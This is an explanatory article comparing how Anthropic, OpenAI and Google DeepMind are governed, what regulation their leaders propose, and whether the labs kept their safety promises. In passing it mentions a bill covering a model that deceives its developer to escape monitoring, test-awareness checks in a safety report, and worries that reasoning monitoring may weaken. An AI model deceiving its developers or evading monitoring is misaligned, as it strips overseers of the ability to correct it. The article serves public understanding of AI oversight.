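Much of this extends the June plan to what happens inside a lab. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The lab with the imaginary model could no longer avoid the rules by keeping the model in-house. The law could also stop further training or use if the model's capabilities had passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

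The speed limit, the most original part, would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to build its successors until 60 to 90 days after it was ready, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei likens this to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without a wait, a lab could use a new model to improve the next one on the day training finished, before anyone understood how the new model behaved. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. The shorter wait suggests that Amodei doesn't think a company can hold back for as long when it acts alone.

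He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) covers both positions. These positions count against the theory that he wants regulation to shield his company, because a company with that aim would normally ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits in return for complying.

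Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to answer the objection that China would overtake a slower America. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists them as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He believes American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of up to 90 days for each major model would use up a good part of that lead unless export controls slowed China as well.

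Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's safeguards against political favouritism are thin. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports and tests mean little unless someone can act on bad results. He thinks a determined company could game the reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy.

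### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

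Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly a lab can move from one model to the next, while Altman and Brockman would limit how capable a model may become, however long it takes to build. They had already suggested a cap on the annual growth of capabilities in 2023, but The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they then thought superintelligence almost impossible to stop. They now write that they would rather never build it than give up human control.

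To measure capability they favour perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It follows directly from L, the average prediction error in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance each time, and 5 if it gives it a one-in-five chance, so lower is better. The measure takes few resources to run and is harder to exhaust than a benchmark with a fixed number of questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier and published the company's own scores, according to Constantin.

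But perplexity is a poor way to set a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, so no particular score marks human-level intelligence. A model's score also depends on which text the testers choose. Further training could teach the imaginary model to break into hospitals without improving its predictions of ordinary prose. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, since it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

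The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman warned in November that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Researchers can already study monitorability, unlike a limit on intelligence.

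As Constantin points out, the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. It asks for common standards but does not ask Congress for a law. In a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until those details exist, no lab can break the rule, and it is much easier to hold Amodei to his own proposal.

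### What was in force by December 2026

The binding rules were modest and came from the states. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that became law mostly required what the industry already did. OpenAI hopes that such laws will converge on a national standard, a process that Lehane (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

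No comparable federal law was in force. Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, would count it as a critical safety incident if a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring and became materially more dangerous as a result. The federal government relied on voluntary testing, although officials had intervened informally over particular models.

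Embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. This was useful evidence from outside the company, but Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their trade secrets.

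The broadest agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed both the accord and the new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. He still wants a law, because a single company that abandoned its promises could put the public at risk.

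## Who can overrule or remove each of them?

Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei wants, most of the people who can overrule the three men are inside their companies or directly above them. Sundar Pichai can overrule or dismiss Hassabis, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have enough votes to replace the board that employs Pichai. Altman answers to a board appointed by a non-profit, but most of the board's members also run the non-profit. Amodei and his co-founders control a majority of Anthropic's shareholder vote, but a trust with no financial stake in the company elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and those four could dismiss him.

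Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are all Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders cannot normally dismiss an executive or stop a product themselves. Lasting control over a chief executive therefore requires the power to choose most of the directors.

### Hassabis and the founders of Google

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so it has no outside shareholders and no board that could defend its leaders against the parent company. Although Hassabis has the title of chair, he and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab day to day, are executives under Pichai. Pichai can cut the lab's computing budget, cancel a project, set a release date or replace either man. Hassabis can argue or resign, and the resignation of a Nobel laureate would embarrass Google, but he has no block of votes to protect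 his job.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) names 14 directors and executive officers as of April 2026, and Hassabis is not among them. Four months later he became Alphabet's chief scientist, which gave him a group-wide title but no authority over Pichai.

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and the board depends on Page and Brin. Alphabet has three classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. On 6 April 2026 there were 5.82 billion Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares, which together carried 14.18 billion votes. Page held 389 million Class B shares, so his part of the vote was:

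389 million × 10 / 14.18 billion = 27.4%

Brin had 25.3% of the votes, which gave him and Page 52.7% together. Every director stands for election each year, and shareholders can remove directors with or without cause. If Page and Brin agree, they can replace the whole board against the wishes of every other shareholder, and the new board could dismiss Pichai. Neither can do this alone, and if they disagreed, their votes would largely cancel out and the other shareholders would decide.

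Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have not run the company since 2019, but they still sit on its board. Page chairs the board's executive committee, whose only other members are Brin and Pichai. Seven of the ten directors count as independent, including the board's chair, John Hennessy, but Page and Brin can decide whether those seven are elected.

Other shareholders can do little, as the June 2026 annual meeting showed. They put forward ten proposals, including one for equal voting rights and one for closer board oversight of AI. The board opposed them all, and all failed. Page and Brin had enough votes to defeat them on their own. Alphabet argued that its share structure had given it stability and the flexibility to compete. It also said that the whole board was responsible for AI risks and that committees already dealt with them, including a Risk and Compliance Committee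 created in October 2025.

Such concentrated control could protect a cautious lab. If Page and Brin let Google DeepMind hold back a profitable model for a year, other investors could not remove them for it. But nobody can make them allow such a delay, and Alphabet's directors do not have the wider legal duties that directors of a public benefit corporation have.

### What Google DeepMind's safety councils can stop

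Google DeepMind has two internal bodies that review its work. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's published AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg leads, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems.

Their clearest power comes from the lab's Frontier Safety Framework. The lab tests whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm unless the lab adds safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the 2025 version of the framework, an appropriate governance body in the company must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Google gives the two councils, and a compliance council at Google itself, as examples.

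A council can therefore delay a release by rejecting the evidence, which is a real check on a team in a hurry but a much weaker one on the company's leaders. Council members are employees, Google wrote the framework and can rewrite it, and the framework does not let a council overrule Pichai or Alphabet's board. Hassabis and his co-founders tried for years, without success, to get oversight that Google could not override.

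### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above it, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which reduced the percentage held by anyone who did not buy. The Foundation has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

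The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights rather than its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time, even if another investor bought most of the ordinary shares.

Dismissing Altman would require a majority vote of OpenAI Group's directors. If they refused, the Foundation's board could replace them with directors who would dismiss him. In practice, this power is weaker than it seems because the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. Directors who had just decided to keep him would be unlikely to remove themselves from the company's board over that decision.

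There is a reasonable case for the overlap between the two boards. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they could not find out what was happening in the company, and Foundation directors who never attended the company's board meetings might know even less. But people who spend most of their time on OpenAI's revenue, computing contracts and planned listing may come to see the Foundation's mission in commercial terms.

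### The attorneys general and the safety committee

State attorneys general have unusual power over OpenAI because its Foundation is a charity. A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, so the law gives that job to the state. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and both states examined its plans to restructure. In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped a proposal that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company.

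In October Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, stated that she did not object to the revised plan, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main conditions were these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
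- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The mission condition goes further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which asks directors to balance several interests. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider profit at all. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a safety question. If a rival launches a strong model and OpenAI's managers propose to finish their own tests in two weeks instead of six, the directors could treat the change as a question of scheduling rather than safety. An attorney general could challenge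 that in court, but only after learning about it.

The committee's power to halt a release is the clearest that any of the three companies has given to a body other than its managers. Its independence is less clear, because only one of its four members, Kolter, was not also a director of the company when the restructuring took effect. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee would be willing to use its power if it needed to.

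### Microsoft, Altman's shares and the listing

Microsoft has a slightly larger stake in OpenAI than the Foundation received, but it can't appoint directors. Its influence comes from contracts. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. As part of the settlement, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft helped to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 without having a vote, and a future board would again have to consider how Microsoft would respond.

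Altman received no shares in the restructuring and, unlike Page, Brin or Amodei, has no significant shareholding to vote in his own defence. He relies on his seats on the two boards, the support of the other directors, and any loyalty he has among staff and investors. On paper, he is the easiest of the three companies' leaders for a board to remove without a fight over votes, but when the board removed him in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

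A stock market listing by OpenAI could change some of this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) described the company in June as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially, but American rules require it to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The published prospectus will show whether OpenAI plans to give Altman shares or extra votes, and how the Foundation's right to appoint directors will work once the company has public shareholders.

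The US government may also become a shareholder in OpenAI. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, the company was in talks with the Trump administration about a government stake, on terms that neither side had disclosed. Under OpenAI's present structure, the stake would not let the government appoint directors. The government would still have influence over the company, because it can already regulate OpenAI, investigate it and buy from it.

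### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from ownership more thoroughly than Alphabet does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Financial Express describe five classes of shares in the prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
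| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only one | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only one | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their Class N shares carry no general votes, so like Microsoft at OpenAI, they have to rely for influence on what they sell to the company and on their contracts with it. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so neither Amazon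 nor Google can use those votes itself. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares.

Technology companies often give some shares more votes than others. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who counted more than one class of shares at 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025. Anthropic differs in having two controlling shares, which have different holders and give power over different things.

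### The founders' 61%

Founder LLC is a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Its single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and kept roughly 240 million, or about 3.2% of the class, according to Financial Express. Since all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, each founder's personal share of the total is:

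3.2% × 49.9% ≈ 1.6%

If the seven vote together, they have:

(7 × 1.6%) + 50.1% ≈ 61%

They own far less of the company than that. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at about 10%. This is lower than their 22% of Class A because total ownership also includes non-voting shares, such as those held by Amazon and Google.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can control the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote, as Protos points out, because each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and the majority decides. Their personal shares bring those four to about 56.5% of the total, although they own less than 6% of the company. They can therefore win any general shareholder vote, even if the other three founders and every public shareholder oppose them.

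Amodei is only one of the seven, so he needs three allies among his co-founders, one of whom is his sister. He also votes 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving, but those add only about 0.03% to his total. He is weaker than a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta by himself. If four of the other co-founders turned against him, they could use the 50.1% to vote him off the board without asking the public shareholders.

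Under the rules in the prospectus, if the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC casts its vote in the same proportions as the public Class A shareholders. A founder loses membership in the LLC if they die, leave Anthropic, sell too many shares or engage in conduct that counts as "cause" for removal, according to The Straits Times. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

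Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say in the 50.1%. The seven can therefore honour their pledge to donate 80% of their shares without losing control to whoever buys them. As they donate, they will have less of their own money at stake in their decisions. A founder with few shares left has less reason to rush out a dangerous model for profit, but also loses less if the company makes an expensive mistake.

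### Why the trust matters more to Amodei's job

The founders' 61% applies to the election of only three of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A shareholders elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other person. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and the founders cannot vote on those seats.

Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold back a new model because of a safety problem, and Amodei insists on releasing it. They can outvote the other three directors, order him to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. The founders could use their 61% to keep him on the board, where he would have one vote in seven, but not to reinstate him as chief executive, because a majority of the board decides who holds that job.

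The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit points out. If one of its four directors sided with him, he would survive by four votes to three. The trustees could then remove that director, elect a replacement and let the board vote again. That would take time, and everyone involved would know the trustees' aim, but public investors could not prevent it.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats and had four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Bernanke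 joined in June and Stubbs in October. With one seat empty, the trustees could split two to two, which would presumably leave the existing directors in place.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so neither Amodei nor the shareholders can vote them out at an annual election. But the trustees have other jobs and must learn most of what they know about Claude from the company. None of them has built a frontier model, so if Amodei wrongly told them a safeguard was adequate, they would need someone else in the company or an outside evaluator to correct him.

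Amodei's colleagues also have influence within the board that supervises him. His sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuses it from some requirements about independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put her on the committee that nominates directors, though she can't choose the four directors chosen by the trust.

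Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Managers have made most decisions about particular models. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to inform the board and the trust. The safety officer was Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. OpenAI's safety committee thus had more direct power to halt a release than Anthropic's trust did, but the trust was more independent of management in removing a chief executive.

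### Would the trust's power hold?

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, on guardians who can override investors to protect a company's mission. Only three companies had ever installed such guardians in a for-profit business: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Fortune's summary, the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in "spectacular failure", and OpenAI's had already broken down once.

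Ben & Jerry's got an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought the company in 2000. The board later accused Unilever of dismissing the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's political activism. Anthropic's trustees are in a better position because they elect the directors who would decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. But legal power was not enough at OpenAI, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

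Anthropic's employees could try to repeat what OpenAI's staff did, though the listing changes their incentives somewhat. According to The Tech Portal, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, but most other sales are restricted for up to 180 days, or up to 365 for founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei during that time, the share price would fall while staff were unable to sell most of their holdings. After the restrictions end, staff could sell their shares before protesting, or sell and not protest at all.

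Someone might also weaken the trust by changing its rules. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend them at the time. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which it now has. Or a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. This last route was a deliberate failsafe against trustees who acted badly, and the required majority was to grow over time. Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", according to the same account.

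*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, treats the failsafe as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement, because investors could override inconvenient trustees if the required majority was low enough. According to the essay, the company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Investors are an odd choice for this role because they are the people most likely to gain if the trust fails.

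The Class F share makes the size of the majority more important. Suppose the failsafe still applies, the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, and the threshold is 75%. The founders would start with about 61% and need another 14 percentage points, which is a little over a third of the roughly 39 points held by the other Class A shareholders. At a threshold of 85%, they would need more than 60% of those votes. If the Class F share does not count, the founders have only about 22% of the Class A vote and would need much wider support. The trust's independence from the founders therefore depends partly on this voting rule.

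Changing the company's charter is harder. Under Delaware law the directors must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the directors. An amendment removing the Class T share's special rights would also normally need the approval of the trust, which holds that share. The same law protects the Foundation's special rights at OpenAI.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of either controlling share. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the seats in any one year, which would slow a hostile buyer. If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

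### The powers compared

The table covers powers within each company's own structure. It leaves out governments, although US federal officials restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

| | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Altman, OpenAI | Amodei, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss him | Pichai. Page and Brin can replace the board above Pichai | A majority of the company's directors, all of whom the Foundation appoints | A majority of the directors. The trust elects four of the seven |
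| Who can halt a release | Pichai and the lab's managers. Internal councils can delay one, but cannot overrule Pichai | Altman, the board, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Amodei or the board. The trust can act only through its directors |
| Who can change the rules | Alphabet's board and managers. Page and Brin decide any shareholder vote | The board and shareholders, with the Foundation's consent to any loss of its rights and notice to two attorneys general | The board and shareholders for the charter. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees |
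| Has anyone used the power? | Google refused the lab independence in 2021. Hassabis gave up daily management in 2026, and accounts differ on whether Google pushed him | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within five days. The committee does not disclose whether it has halted a release | The trust has elected directors. There is no public record of it removing one or trying to remove Amodei |

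## Have they done what they said they would do?

AI companies often make promises too vague to break. OpenAI's charter commits it to helping a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first, but OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed", and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show otherwise.

A promise is evidence of a leader's priorities if it was specific, if keeping it required a sacrifice, and if outsiders can check whether it was kept. The sacrifice matters because any company will keep a promise that requires none. A company that announces a change to its promise before acting on it is more honest than one that leaves the promise in place and breaks it. But if the company changes the promise just as keeping it becomes difficult, the original promise was weak evidence of its leader's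 priorities.

### Google's weapons ban and its late safety reports

In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the principles that replaced it. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the bans with promises of human oversight, testing and respect for international law.

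The weapons ban was a meaningful promise because it was specific and cost Google military business. Google gave it up, but did so publicly, so anyone could compare the old principles with the new ones. The replacement is much harder to break because Google decides how much oversight is appropriate.

Hassabis had made similar commitments himself. By his account, he sold DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In July 2018 he, Legg and Suleyman signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The 2025 change removed a rule much like his condition for the sale, though it did not break the narrower 2018 pledge. He may have put his name to the change because he had concluded that democracies need AI for their defence, or he may have accepted a decision that Google's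 leaders had already made.

In July 2023, at the White House, Google and other AI companies promised to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of each significant new model they released. Google made further promises about transparency at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety document, a short model card, 22 days later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. It had earlier described the March version as experimental and said that documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

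Neither set of promises gave a deadline, so Google did not clearly break their wording. But people could use the model for three weeks before they could read how Google had tested it, and calling it "experimental" did not protect them. Publishing on time would have required little of Google, so the lapse looks more like haste than a hard choice between safety and profit.

Google disclosed much more about Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced at the end of September 2026. Its safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers biological and cyber risks, testing by outsiders, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages, plus a 14-page model card, and approves of the length. But he found the report frustrating to use, because he often could not tell what a score meant and Google sometimes compared Argon with whichever older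 model made it look better. Outsiders still cannot check everything in the report.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over those four years.

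OpenAI never explained how it would measure the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of its existing chips for the whole period, or a total amount of computing that it could hand over late. The pledge was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if that power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. Even so, a fifth of its 2023 computing power was a lot to take away from its products.

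Ten months later both leaders left in the same week and the team disbanded. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman and Brockman replied that they would accept release delays if models had not reached the company's "safety bar", but they did not claim to have delivered the computing power.

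OpenAI probably broke this promise, which would have been expensive to keep. Some of the evidence comes from people who lost an argument about resources, and every research team wants more chips. Sutskever also had another reason to leave, because he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. But OpenAI could have answered the charge by publishing what the team received, and it has not done so.

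Other safety researchers left that year. Leike soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him in August, though he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment work. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI closed his team too. The departures show that many of the people who worked on the risks of advanced AI no longer wanted to do so at OpenAI, but their reasons varied too much to count as one protest.

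OpenAI's exit agreements made such promises harder to check. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to agree never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, and risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Only insiders knew how much computing power the superalignment team had received, and the agreements discouraged them from telling the public after they left.

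Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares and carried his signature. The signature makes him responsible, but it does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the threat within days of the first report and released most former employees from their promises.

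### OpenAI's promises about its non-profit

In 2019, Altman and his colleagues promised that OpenAI's non-profit would control the company and own whatever the company earned above the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI has since abandoned the promise about earnings. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to abandon the promise about control.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into an ordinary public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit would have received shares but lost control. OpenAI said that it needed more money than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares. It withdrew the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the promise of non-profit control survived, at least on paper. Because OpenAI changed course only after officials who could challenge the plan became involved, the withdrawal is weak evidence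 that Altman would have kept the promise if nobody could have enforced it.

OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, and the Foundation received about a quarter of the company instead. Altman told staff that a cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

That is a coherent reason, and the Foundation's stake is worth far more today than the old claim on distant profits would have sold for. But if AGI does create almost unlimited wealth, the old terms would have given the non-profit nearly all of the gain, and it now owns only a minority of the company. To attract investors, Altman gave away some of what OpenAI had promised the public.

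In April 2026, Altman made a new promise that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. This promise takes little effort to keep and is fairly easy to check. It would not have prevented either of the earlier changes, because OpenAI announced both.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. As a model approached the next level, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready. If it did not, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the policy's words as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise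 to pause dangerous AI development*.

Few promises in the industry were as specific as this one or could have cost as much. Anthropic kept part of it in May 2025, when it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards included filters on the model's answers and stronger protection for its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against some of the company's own employees.

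Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense given the competition (AI Coachella Valley, *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge*, 2026). The company gave Business Insider the same reason and added that governments had failed to regulate effectively (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Semafor reported that Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

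Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with a published roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, reviews by outsiders and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic had revised the document three more times by 26 May.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and there is no public record that it failed to make a required pause before it changed the terms.

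That defence has limits. A promise to pause has value mainly when competitors are close behind, because a company with no competitors loses little by pausing. Anthropic's founders knew in 2023 that they would have competitors, and their case for building AI depended on staying more careful than others under competitive pressure. The new policy gives outsiders more information, through risk reports that show what the company knows about its models, but a company can publish an alarming report and carry on training.

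### The claim that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, citing its decision to hold back the first Claude as an example. Some people who had spoken to its leaders understood them to have promised never to release a model that advanced the frontier. They complained in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it beat GPT-4 on standard tests. Employees replied that the company had never made that promise in public.

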